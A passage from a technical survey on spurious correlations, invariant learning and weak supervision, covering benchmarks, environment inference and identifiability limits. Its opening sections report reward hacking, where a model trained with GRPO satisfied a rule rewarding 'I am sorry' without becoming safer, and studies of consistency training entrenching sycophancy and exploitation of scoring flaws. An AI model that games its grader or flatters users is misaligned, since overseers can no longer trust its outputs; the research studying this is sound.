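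If the open-ended version has the lower risk, its coefficient can turn negative, and AIR then pushes its reward down. Wang and colleagues intend this, since a suspiciously high reward may mean the model has fooled the judge. The negative coefficient would also hold back a model that truly does better when it can answer freely.

They trained Qwen-2.5-14B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and tested it on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. Their main measure is group accuracy, the percentage of tasks on which the model gets every version right:

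| Test prompts | Method | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like training | GRPO | 71.2 | 34.3 | 64.6 | 56.7 |
| Like training | With V-REx | 35.4 | 7.2 | 60.7 | 34.4 |
| Like training | With AIR | 84.6 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 69.4 |
| Out-of-distribution | GRPO | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 | 23.1 |
| Out-of-distribution | With V-REx | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 | 18.3 |
| Out-of-distribution | With AIR | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 | 56.5 |

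The paper's headline gains of 12.71% and 33.49% are the percentage-point differences between GRPO and GRPO with AIR in the last column. The out-of-distribution prompts cover the same three domains, but other models and procedures wrote them. Group accuracy is strict because one wrong answer makes the whole group count as wrong. Ordinary accuracy on the out-of-distribution prompts rose by 13 points, from 72.7% to 85.8%.

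V-REx hurt performance mainly on safety and moral reasoning, and had little effect on mathematics, where rules can grade most versions. This fits the gradient argument. Wang and colleagues also replaced the judge with a rule that rewarded any answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". The model trained with GRPO alone learned to satisfy the rule without becoming safer, while AIR still improved safety. Training could therefore work even when a weak supervisor grades open-ended answers very poorly, provided that some version of each task has a reliable grade.

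### Copying the clean answer

BCT and ACT have no such outside check. They train the model to match what it does on the clean prompt, including its mistakes. Suppose a grader treats answers as good because they cite sources, and a user adds an opinion about the answer. Perfect consistency would remove the opinion's influence, but the grader would still treat answers as good because they cite sources.

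Irpan and colleagues could filter out bad targets for harmful requests because refusals are easy to recognize. A weak supervisor who can't tell which answers are correct has no comparable filter.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to show particular faults, then applied consistency training. In models made sycophantic, BCT raised sycophancy by 10.0 percentage points and ACT by 18.8, though the BCT result was not statistically significant. In models that had learned to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, BCT reduced the fault by 48.5 points and ACT by 55.2. In models that had learned a spurious correlation from restaurant reviews, neither method had a reliable effect.

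Africa and Mani say their results differ from Irpan and colleagues' because their own models' clean answers were often already sycophantic. This explanation may be incomplete, because their example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which gives the model no opinion to agree with.

### When the addition should change the answer

Someone must also decide that the text added to a prompt is irrelevant, and one of Africa and Mani's examples shows how easily this can go wrong. The clean prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user will accept significant risks for higher returns. Training teaches the model to answer as if the user had not said this. That may be wise for an emergency fund, but the same statement should change the advice if the question is about long-term investments.

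*BASIL* (2025) argues that a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance and option B 40%, and the user says, "I think it's B." If the user is guessing, the model should keep B at 40%. If such users are right 90% of the time, independently of the model, the odds for B become (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.1) = 6, a probability of about 86%, and the model should switch to B. Chua and colleagues use random suggestions, so their training data match the first case regardless of who eventually uses the model.

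Their results show some sign of this drawback. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on tasks that require repeating a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after BCT.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) proposes testing models with messages that merely disagree, which they should resist, and messages that supply new evidence, which they should respond to. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) calls separating sycophancy from useful updating an open goal.

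Han and colleagues' safety experiments use the same loss in the opposite direction. The frozen copy's prompt includes a relevant safety fact, such as that whole cherry tomatoes are dangerous for toddlers, while the prompt for the model in training contains only a parent's request for a recipe. The model learns to answer as if the fact were in its prompt. The developer has to choose which prompt provides the target, because the loss doesn't determine this.

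## How the methods compare under common tests

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from the papers that introduced the methods. In each paper, the researchers chose the datasets, tuned their own method and decided how much effort to put into the baseline. When researchers run many methods under one protocol, most of the gains shrink.

### Three benchmarks from 2020 to 2023

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, which serve as environments. The study held out one domain at a time for testing, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each of nine algorithms, and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

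ERM averaged 67.0%. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of a network's features across domains, had the highest average, at 67.2%. IRM averaged 66.0% and group DRO, with domains as its groups, 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing settings, and no method beat ERM by more than a point under any of them. ERM also beat the best published result on all four datasets where they made that comparison, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. Some earlier methods may have looked good only because their ERM baselines were weak, although those methods might also improve with the same changes.

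Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worried that recoloured digits and cartoons were poor guides to the changes a deployed model meets, so they built *WILDS* from ten datasets with natural shifts, such as new hospitals, camera traps, countries and users. They kept only datasets on which ERM did clearly worse after the shift, which left plenty of room for improvement. ERM still scored higher than CORAL, IRM and group DRO on eight of the ten. At identifying animals in images from new camera traps, ERM had an F1 score of 31.0 and IRM 15.1.

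The clear exception was CivilComments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM also gained about ten points, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their code, which sampled the rare groups more often. Every group in the CivilComments test set also occurs in training, but in different proportions, and group DRO is designed for this kind of change.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents SubpopBench, which covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with over 10,000 trained models. The main comparison hides the group labels in both training and validation, so methods that need groups use the classes instead. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 52.9% for Learning from Failure, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for deep feature reweighting.

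Results vary widely around these averages. Deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.7% to 75.8% on the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert. On Living17, whose test photographs show subtypes of each class that are absent from training, it lowered accuracy from 27.7% to 26.3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms help with spurious correlations and imbalanced classes, but not when an attribute is merely rare or entirely new. They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. In diagnosis, such a model could find more of the sick patients but also raise more false alarms.

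### Recent tests with pretrained models

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video, sound and text. They tested ERM and eight specialised methods on six datasets and 95 tasks, mostly starting from pretrained networks, and trained 7,402 networks in all. They report that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none is best in every case. MBCD, for instance, did best on kitchen videos with sound (64.9%, against 59.8% for ERM) but came last at diagnosing motor faults.

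"Marginal" fairly describes the results on sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but is less fair for motor faults, where the figures were 78.2% and 69.9%. MOOSA, which adds self-supervised tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, had a higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. JAT, which trains features to look the same in every domain, also beat ERM in all ten, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. Both remained far below a model trained on the target domain itself, which diagnosed 99.9% of the motor faults correctly. The benchmark did not include IRM, group DRO or training on edits, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

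Fine-tuning can also reduce the robustness that a pretrained model already had. In a preliminary experiment, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, 2025) fine-tuned an image model on sketches and tested it on photographs, paintings and clip art. None of the robust fine-tuning methods they considered did better on these new domains than the same model without fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy. A developer may therefore gain more from a better pretrained model than from a better correction method.

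### Five corrections with very little data

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender tested methods that the older benchmarks had left out, under much harsher conditions. They used five image datasets:

- Squares, where the core feature is the brightness of a small square and the spurious one is the brightness of the background;
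- Smiling, with faces from CelebA and a watermark whose opacity is spurious;
- Blond, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature;
- Camelyon17, with tissue that may contain a tumour and a colour cast that differs between two hospitals;
- Follicles, the rat ovary images in which size is spurious.

For each of the first four, they drew 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of images, which leaves 8 training and 2 validation images in each of the two small groups. In the asymmetric version, the spurious feature is evenly split in one class and almost absent from the other, so there is only one small group, of the same size. They kept the natural proportions of Follicles.

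Each correction started from the same ResNet-18, which had learned the spurious feature through ordinary training. The table gives average accuracy over the four groups, in percent. Where a cell has two figures, the first uses true group labels and the second uses labels that Delzer and Bender found by clustering explanations. P-ClArC projects out a concept direction, and RR-ClArC penalizes sensitivity to it.

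| Test | Uncorrected | Counterfactual knowledge distillation | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 52.1 / 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 73.9 / 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |
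| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.8 / 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 |
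| Mean, true labels | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation scored highest in six of the nine tests and needs no group labels. But its teacher was again an oracle, this time trained on equal-sized groups. The method made four edits of every training and validation image, so for a dataset of 1,000 images the oracle supplied 4,000 judgements, drawing on data that no other method used. Delzer and Bender assume that a human expert could judge the edits equally well, but they did not test this.

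They also have a stake in the result. Bender is the first author of *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which introduced the winning method, and both of them worked on the later paper by Bender and colleagues. They do report that the method failed on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, and say they could not find the cause. The method's lead also depends on the measure. Its worst-group accuracy, averaged over the nine tests, was 63.4%, against 60.5% for RR-ClArC.

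Deep feature reweighting works best with held-out data, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare and used 32 training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly. The loss was therefore close to zero, and the last layer hardly changed. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images, the method came second.

### Finding groups by clustering explanations

Four of the five corrections need group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts images by the evidence a trained model used. It starts with a heatmap hᵢ for each image. To make one, the method divides the model's output among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels or to some layer in between. Two heatmaps that are near neighbours receive the similarity

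sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

and all other pairs receive zero. With S as the matrix of similarities and D as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the method then computes

L = I − D⁻¹S

and uses the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the images. If the heatmaps fell into two sets with no similarity between them, L would have two zero eigenvalues, and the coordinates would separate the sets perfectly. A person then looks at the clusters and decides what each one stands for, such as "the model looked at the watermark".

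On Squares, this worked almost perfectly. On the symmetric Smiling data, Delzer and Bender marked 30 non-smiling faces as having an opaque watermark, and only 20% of those labels were right. In four of the nine tests, including both versions of Blond, they got no usable set of labels. In the other five, using the found labels instead of the true ones lowered each method's score by 0.8 to 3.9 points on average.

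Even these results overstate how well the procedure works. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings, knowing which feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reached the same labels. Sometimes the clusters matched a feature nobody had planned, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour of the portraits. This is a failure to recover the planned groups, but those features may also have been spurious, and a developer would want to know about them.

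### The same tissue images in two tests

On Camelyon17, the correction methods scored below ERM in WILDS but raised accuracy in Delzer and Bender's study. WILDS trains the model on images from some hospitals and tests it on images from another. ERM scored 70.3%, group DRO 68.4%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%. Delzer and Bender's symmetric version used two hospitals and tied the hospital to the diagnosis in 98% of images. In that version, group DRO raised accuracy from 55.3% to 72.6%, and RR-ClArC raised it to 81.3%.

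In the constructed test, the developer knows the one feature that matters, and the data come from the same two hospitals in different proportions. A new hospital may differ in staining, scanners and patients at once, and the developer can't tell from the old hospitals' labels which of these differences will matter. Most of the large gains in this field come from constructed tests, including Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and the texts into which Grunenwald and colleagues inserted words.

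The methods can also make large gains on natural data. Group DRO gained 14 points on CivilComments and 33 points on CheXpert, where it used classes as its groups. The best method on Follicles gained 11 points. In all three datasets, the test groups had also appeared in training, which may matter more than whether the correlation was constructed.

### Choosing among trained models

Every method has settings, such as the weight of a penalty or the moment to stop, and a developer has to pick one of the resulting models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete until it specifies how to do this. Their results for Colored MNIST show why. When they chose among IRM models by accuracy on data held out from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they chose by accuracy on data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. The trained models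 were the same in both cases. (These are averages over three test environments, so 52% is about what a model would get with 73% on two of them and 10% on the one where the colours are reversed.)

The thousand labelled answers show how a validation set can favour the wrong model. Suppose the validation data have the same proportions, and the developer must choose between the rule "sourced means good" and a grader that recognizes correctness 90% of the time in every group:

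| Measure on validation data | "Sourced means good" | Grader of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the worse class | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 90% |
| Average accuracy with equal-sized groups | 50% | 90% |

The developer can compute the first two measures from the labels alone, but using either to choose a model leads to the wrong choice. *SpurBreast* (Won et al., 2025) deliberately reproduces this problem in breast scans by linking a feature such as ethnicity to the presence of a tumour in the training and validation data but not in the test data. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected model for the symmetric Camelyon17 data scored 99% on its validation images and 55.3% on the balanced test.

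Yang and colleagues are more optimistic about choosing the stopping point by accuracy on the worse class. On six datasets, this gave worst-group accuracy that averaged 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when choosing by overall accuracy. But much of the advantage probably comes from imbalanced classes. On MetaShift, the only one of the six that they list as having a spurious correlation and no other shift, the shortfalls were 1.5 and 1.9 points.

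The last two measures in the table select the right grader, but someone must first record which answers cite sources, or collect answers in which sourcing and correctness are unrelated. Anyone who can do either already has the knowledge the method was supposed to make unnecessary, and could train on the same data.

Such a set must also be large enough to tell accurate models from inaccurate ones. With two validation images in a group, a model that is right on 30% of the group classifies both correctly 9% of the time. If a developer tries 50 such models and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly classify both images correctly. A model that is right on 80% of the group will miss at least one of the two 36% of the time.

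On the symmetric Smiling data with found labels, the selected RR-ClArC model scored 57.0%, although another of the 20 leading candidates would have done about as well as the best model chosen with true labels. RR-ClArC has many settings, and Delzer and Bender suspect that group DRO was steadier partly because it gave them fewer to choose from.

Validating on a whole held-out environment makes it unnecessary to name the spurious feature. WILDS does this with hospitals and camera traps that appear in neither the training nor the test data. The approach assumes that the held-out environment differs from the training environments in the same way as the environment where the model will be used. In Colored MNIST, the environments differ in the strength and even the direction of the link between colour and label. Choosing settings there by leaving out one training environment at a time lowered accuracy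 from 52.0% to 34.2% for ERM and from 51.8% to 36.3% for IRM.

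## What data alone cannot reveal about the right invariance

Validating on a held-out hospital or website requires knowing where each example came from, which many datasets don't record. Several methods therefore try to infer the environments from the inputs and labels alone. They do well on the standard benchmarks, but only because they assume in advance what kind of feature is spurious.

### Inferring the environments

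Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method called EIIL. It starts from a reference model Φ, usually one trained with ERM, and looks for the split of the training data that makes this model look least invariant. Each example i gets a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e, and the loss in that environment becomes

R̃ᵉ(q) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) ℓ(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

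EIIL keeps the reference model fixed and adjusts the probabilities to maximize the IRMv1 penalty. It then trains a new model on the resulting environments with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model for the thousand answers is the rule "sourced means good", the worst split puts the 950 answers that fit the rule in one environment and the 50 exceptions in the other. Sourcing then always matches the label in the first environment and never in the second. Correctness always matches it in both, so IRM has to use correctness. Methods based on a first model's mistakes would make the same split.

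Inferred environments can work better than the original ones. In the two original training environments of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, a much weaker contrast than 100% and 0%. IRM's test accuracy was 68.4% with inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% with inferred environments and 84.6% with the true groups, compared with 60.3% for ERM.

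EIIL backfires when its reference model has learned the core feature. Suppose the label matches correctness 90% of the time and sourcing 80% of the time, with independent mismatches. A reference model that judges by correctness makes mistakes only on the mislabelled answers, so EIIL puts those answers in a separate environment. Correctness then matches the label 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, while sourcing matches it 80% of the time in both. IRM therefore drops correctness and keeps sourcing.

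Creager and colleagues found this failure on Colored MNIST when they varied the share of wrong labels. When more than 20% were wrong, ERM learned colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. When fewer than 10% were wrong, ERM learned shape and EIIL failed. EIIL worked at every noise level with a reference model programmed to use only colour, but programming that model requires knowing that colour is spurious.

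### Different core features, identical data

A better reference model can't solve this problem in general. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) argues this for graph data, such as molecules, and the argument applies equally well to the answers.

Imagine two developers who each collect answers from two websites, with half the labels "good" on each site. One wants to know whether answers are correct, and the other wants to know whether they are well documented. For the developer interested in correctness, correctness disagrees with the label 20% of the time on both sites, while sourcing disagrees 10% of the time on site 1 and 30% on site 2. For the developer interested in documentation, the same numbers apply with the two features exchanged. If the features disagree with the label independently, the percentages of answers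 are:

| Features that agree with the label | Correctness is core: site 1 | Correctness is core: site 2 | Sourcing is core: site 1 | Sourcing is core: site 2 | Sites pooled, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 56 | 72 | 56 | 64 |
| Only correctness | 8 | 24 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Only sourcing | 18 | 14 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Neither | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Anyone who knows which site each answer came from can find the core feature by checking which feature's rate of agreement stays the same across sites. Without the site labels, both developers have the same data, so a learning algorithm must treat both cases the same way, even with more data or a larger network. A model that relies on correctness alone would therefore be right for one developer and wrong for the other.

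Chen and colleagues try to exclude such cases by assuming that the core and spurious features are never equally predictive. This removes the tie in the table, but it does not rule out an earlier example from *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022). In that example's pooled data, a digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and its colour 85%. Shape could be the core feature, with colour agreeing 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Colour could also be the core feature, with shape agreeing 80% and 70% of the time. Colour is the stronger predictor in every environment in both cases, so knowing that the two strengths differ doesn't identify the core feature. Lin and colleagues also prove that for any such pooled distribution, some other choice of core and spurious features would produce the same data.

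They tested this by building both datasets. The test accuracies, in percent, are:

| Method | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the core feature alone | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both.

XRM, which infers environments from two networks' confident mistakes, has the same limit. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that group DRO averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets with XRM's environments and 80.6% with human group labels. But in the paper's own version of the digit test, XRM with group DRO scored 71% and ERM 37% when shape was the core feature, and 57% and 85% when colour was. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that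 a developer can't determine from the training data which of the two methods to use. XRM relies on spurious features being the fastest to learn, as they tend to be in the standard benchmarks.

### Using the date or place

ZIN asks for less than a full set of environment labels. The developer supplies some extra information Z about each example, such as when or where someone collected it. A function ρ(Z) sorts the examples into K environments, and training minimizes

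average loss + λ Σₖ [loss of the shared classifier in environment k − loss of the best classifier for environment k]

Training adjusts the features and the shared classifier to minimize this objective, and adjusts ρ to maximize the penalty. ZIN therefore searches for the split by date or place that most clearly exposes an unstable feature.

Whether this works depends on two conditions. Write H(Y | A) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once A is known, X_v for the core features and X_s for any one spurious feature:

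- H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ, so no split by Z adds information about the label once the core features are known.
- H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) > 0 for some ρ, so at least one split makes the spurious feature's link to the label change.

Suppose the sites in the table for correctness are really two years, and Z is the date. Given only whether an answer is correct, the uncertainty about its label is 0.72 bits, and knowing the year doesn't reduce it. Given only whether the answer cites sources, the uncertainty is also 0.72 bits, but knowing the year reduces it to an average of 0.68. So the date meets both conditions.

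The conditions are sufficient because, when they hold, no split penalizes the core features, and some split penalizes any selection that includes a spurious feature. With a suitable λ, the core features alone then have the lowest objective. The conditions are also necessary for ZIN. If Z contains information about the label that the core features lack, some split makes the core features look unstable, and ZIN drops some of them. If a spurious feature is stable under every split, ZIN can add it without penalty and predict better.

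These proofs cover a method that selects from a list of separate features, each of which adds some information about the label. They also assume that adding another feature can't hide an unstable one. Lin and colleagues extend the results to linear combinations of features but prove no guarantee for deep networks.

EIIL breaks the first condition because it can assign each example to an environment individually and so sort examples by their labels. Other choices of Z can break it less obviously. Climate, for example, helps determine what grows in a place, so it carries information about the land cover label. When ZIN classified land cover from satellite data and was tested on Africa, it scored 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, and ERM scored 58.3%.

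No test on the data can confirm the first condition, because it refers to the core features, which the developer is still trying to find. Suppose the developer wants to judge correctness, but the labellers made mistakes 10% of the time in the first year and 30% in the second, while sourcing agreed with the label 80% of the time in both. ZIN would keep sourcing and drop correctness. The same data, including the dates, could come from a developer who wanted well-documented answers and whose labellers were equally careful in both years. To use the date safely, the developer has to know that the labellers' accuracy did not change.

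Some recent methods require this judgement at the start. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the features of industrial datasets into invariant and domain-specific, then create environments by clustering the examples on the domain-specific features. These environments can reveal only instability related to the features that the designer classed as domain-specific.

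### How different the environments must be

Even known environments may not identify the core feature. An example that Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, take from earlier work has a cause x₁ of the label y and an effect x₂ of it:

y = x₁ + noise,  x₂ = my + noise

Here y and the noise in x₂ both have variance 1. The best weight for predicting y from x₂ alone is m/(m² + 1), which is 0.4 both when m = 0.5 and when m = 2. With only those two environments, x₂ therefore looks as invariant as x₁. A third environment with m = 1 would reveal the difference, since the weight there is 0.5. Comparing the prediction errors, as invariant causal prediction does, would also reveal it, because their variance is 0.8 when m = 0.5 and 0.2 when m = 2.

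According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026), a perfect comparison of environments would find that the invariant sets of variables are exactly those that contain all the label's direct causes and none of its effects. This requires that the environments never change how the label arises from its direct causes, and that they differ enough to expose every other kind of set. Many sets usually qualify, and the smallest contains only the direct causes. Testing for invariance on finite data is harder. Two natural tests, designed to reject a truly invariant set 5% of the time, rejected it 49% and 100% of the time.

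Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much the environments differ with a separation parameter γ. Let μₑⱼ be the average value of spurious feature j in environment e, given the core features. Then

γ² = E[ maxⱼ (maxₑ μₑⱼ − minₑ μₑⱼ)² ]

where the expectation is over the core features. For each value of the core features, γ uses the spurious feature whose average differs most between environments.

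Their clearest results are for a model in which the label y is a linear function of the core features plus Gaussian noise, and each spurious feature is mₑy plus Gaussian noise. Only the strengths mₑ vary between environments. If the strengths are the same everywhere, γ is zero and all the environments have the same distribution, so no amount of data can identify the core features.

When γ is above zero, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

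k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the input, k the number of core dimensions, and |E| the number of environments. Well below this threshold, every method has a large error in the worst case. Well above it, some method has an error that shrinks as the data grow, though it may take impractically long to run. With two environments and one spurious feature, strengths of 1.0 and 1.1 give γ = 0.1, while 1.0 and 1.5 give γ = 0.5 and require 25 times fewer examples. Adding more environments that are no more different from one another doesn't reduce the total.

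The formula also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, so there must be more environments than spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold for IRM. Zhou and colleagues assume that the core features have the same distribution in every environment, and they assume some of the formula's regularity conditions without proving them.

In the simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features identified from 20% to 100%. The results on photographs are weaker evidence, because the "high diversity" versions of CelebA and Waterbirds also have a weaker spurious correlation. ERM, which ignores environments, gained 13 and 16 points of worst-group accuracy on those versions, more than IRM's 8 and 12.

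### When the data suffice but the search is too long

The data may identify the core features without giving any practical way to find them. An exhaustive search would have to check about a million subsets for 20 features and about 10³⁰ for 100.

Zhou and colleagues construct a family of problems in which exhaustive search needs only a moderate number of examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can succeed. The result assumes that finding a certain kind of hidden predictive direction is hard, which they say doesn't follow from existing results. The spurious feature in their construction is a single extra column that is easy to detect. The hard part is finding the predictive direction among the other columns, which would be just as hard without the spurious feature.

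Gu and colleagues address invariance more directly. They consider a developer who knows the exact covariances in two environments and asks whether any set of features has the same non-zero least-squares weights in both. This question is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm answers it in every case unless P = NP. It remains hard, under a slightly weaker notion of NP-hardness, even when the environments differ enough to identify the right features. By contrast, ordinary least squares on the same covariances can be solved in polynomial time.

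Both results are about worst cases. Zhou and colleagues list conditions that make the search practical, such as core and spurious features being uncorrelated within each environment, and suggest that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds are among the easier cases.

### Whether pretraining supplies the missing information

The pooling argument assumes that an algorithm has only the pooled data, but a pretrained model also uses what it learned earlier. This can help when the earlier training fits the new task. ImageNet's labels mostly name objects rather than backgrounds, which is some reason to expect a network trained on them to represent the bird well. But the same pretrained model would favour the same feature for the two developers with identical answers, so it would be wrong for one of them.

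An instruction can separate the two cases. If one developer asks a language model to judge correctness and the other asks it to judge documentation, the developers have given the model information that the labels lack. The model still has to be able to recognize what they ask for.

A preference for some features over others is also an assumption about similarity. In the toy model f = w₁c + w₂(2s), suppose that before training the two weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance between the outputs for two answers is then

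cc′ + 4ss′

which is exactly the kernel K from the start. Someone who believes that sourcing matters less would give w₂ a smaller variance, which reduces the 4. They would thereby treat answers that differ only in their sources as more alike.

Pooled data can override this kind of prior without showing which feature is core. In the table above, least squares assigns a weight of 0.44 to both correctness and sourcing (each coded as ±1), and with enough data, any prior that allows both features leads to the same weights. Only a prior that rules out sourcing completely keeps the weight on sourcing at zero.

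Pooled data cannot change a prior belief about which feature is core, because the data are equally likely whichever feature it is. A developer who starts out 90% sure that correctness is the core feature will still be 90% sure after a million answers. Data from new environments can change the belief. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports simulations in which two different sets of features were both invariant across two environments, and only one remained invariant when a third environment was added.

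## When the supervisor makes the same mistake as the model

Pooled inputs and labels aren't enough to identify the core feature, so someone has to supply the missing information, and that person may rely on the spurious feature too. Suppose a reviewer judges the thousand answers only by whether they cite sources, labeling all 500 sourced answers "good" and all 500 unsourced ones "bad". The labels are right for 950 answers, so a spot check would find few errors. On harder questions, where sourcing and correctness are unrelated, the reviewer would be right half the time, and so would a model that learned the same rule.

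Real reviewers are rarely this consistent. The example is only an illustration, but it makes clear which corrections depend on the labels.

### The corrections applied to the reviewer's labels

Two of the groups that Group DRO and reweighting use are now empty, because the reviewer never approves an unsourced answer or rejects a sourced one. The other two have 500 answers each, so there is nothing to rebalance. The rule "sourced means good" has a worst-group accuracy of 100% on these labels, while a perfect judge of correctness has 95%, so tuning would also select the wrong model.

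Suppose IRM is trained on answers from two websites, where sourcing coincides with correctness 95% and 85% of the time. The reviewer labels answers by their sourcing but misreads it in one answer in ten on both sites. Sourcing then matches the labels 90% of the time on each site, so its best weight is 2.20 on both. Correctness matches the labels 86% and 78% of the time, with best weights of 1.82 and 1.27. IRM therefore keeps sourcing and drops correctness. More websites would not help, because the reviewer applies the same rule everywhere.

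If the developer asks for edits that flip the label, the reviewer will delete the citations from good answers and add some to bad ones. Across the 2,000 originals and edits, sourcing matches every label and correctness matches only 1,000. An original and its edit together contribute y(c, 2s) − y(c, −2s) = (0, 4ys) to the first training step. The correctness terms cancel, so that step doesn't change the weight on correctness. With competent edits, the sourcing terms cancelled in the same way.

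Some methods look for a first model's mistakes and give those examples extra weight when training a second model. If the first model judges answers by their sources, it agrees with all the reviewer's labels, so these methods find no mistakes. If it has learned to judge correctness instead, its 50 apparent mistakes are the answers the reviewer mislabelled, and giving them extra weight pushes the second model towards judging answers by their sources.

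The reviewer would also mark citations as the relevant part of an answer and would see no reason to remove a concept direction for them. Consistency training would not remove the model's reliance on sources.

Some of these methods would work if somebody other than the reviewer supplied one correct fact, that citations don't matter. A developer who knows this can give each answer a twin with its citations added or removed, and keep the reviewer's label. Sourcing then matches 1,000 of the 2,000 labels and correctness matches 1,900. Removing the sourcing direction has a similar effect, since correctness is the best predictor left. Knowing the fact doesn't help Group DRO, because its small groups are still empty. Both corrections also depend on the thousand answers being easy ones. If the reviewer had labelled the harder questions, correctness would match only half the labels with or without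 the twins.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another use for such a fact. The developer trains the model with a written description of the evaluator, including its flaws. When people use the model, the developer replaces that description with one of an ideal evaluator. The training description can include only flaws that somebody already knows about.

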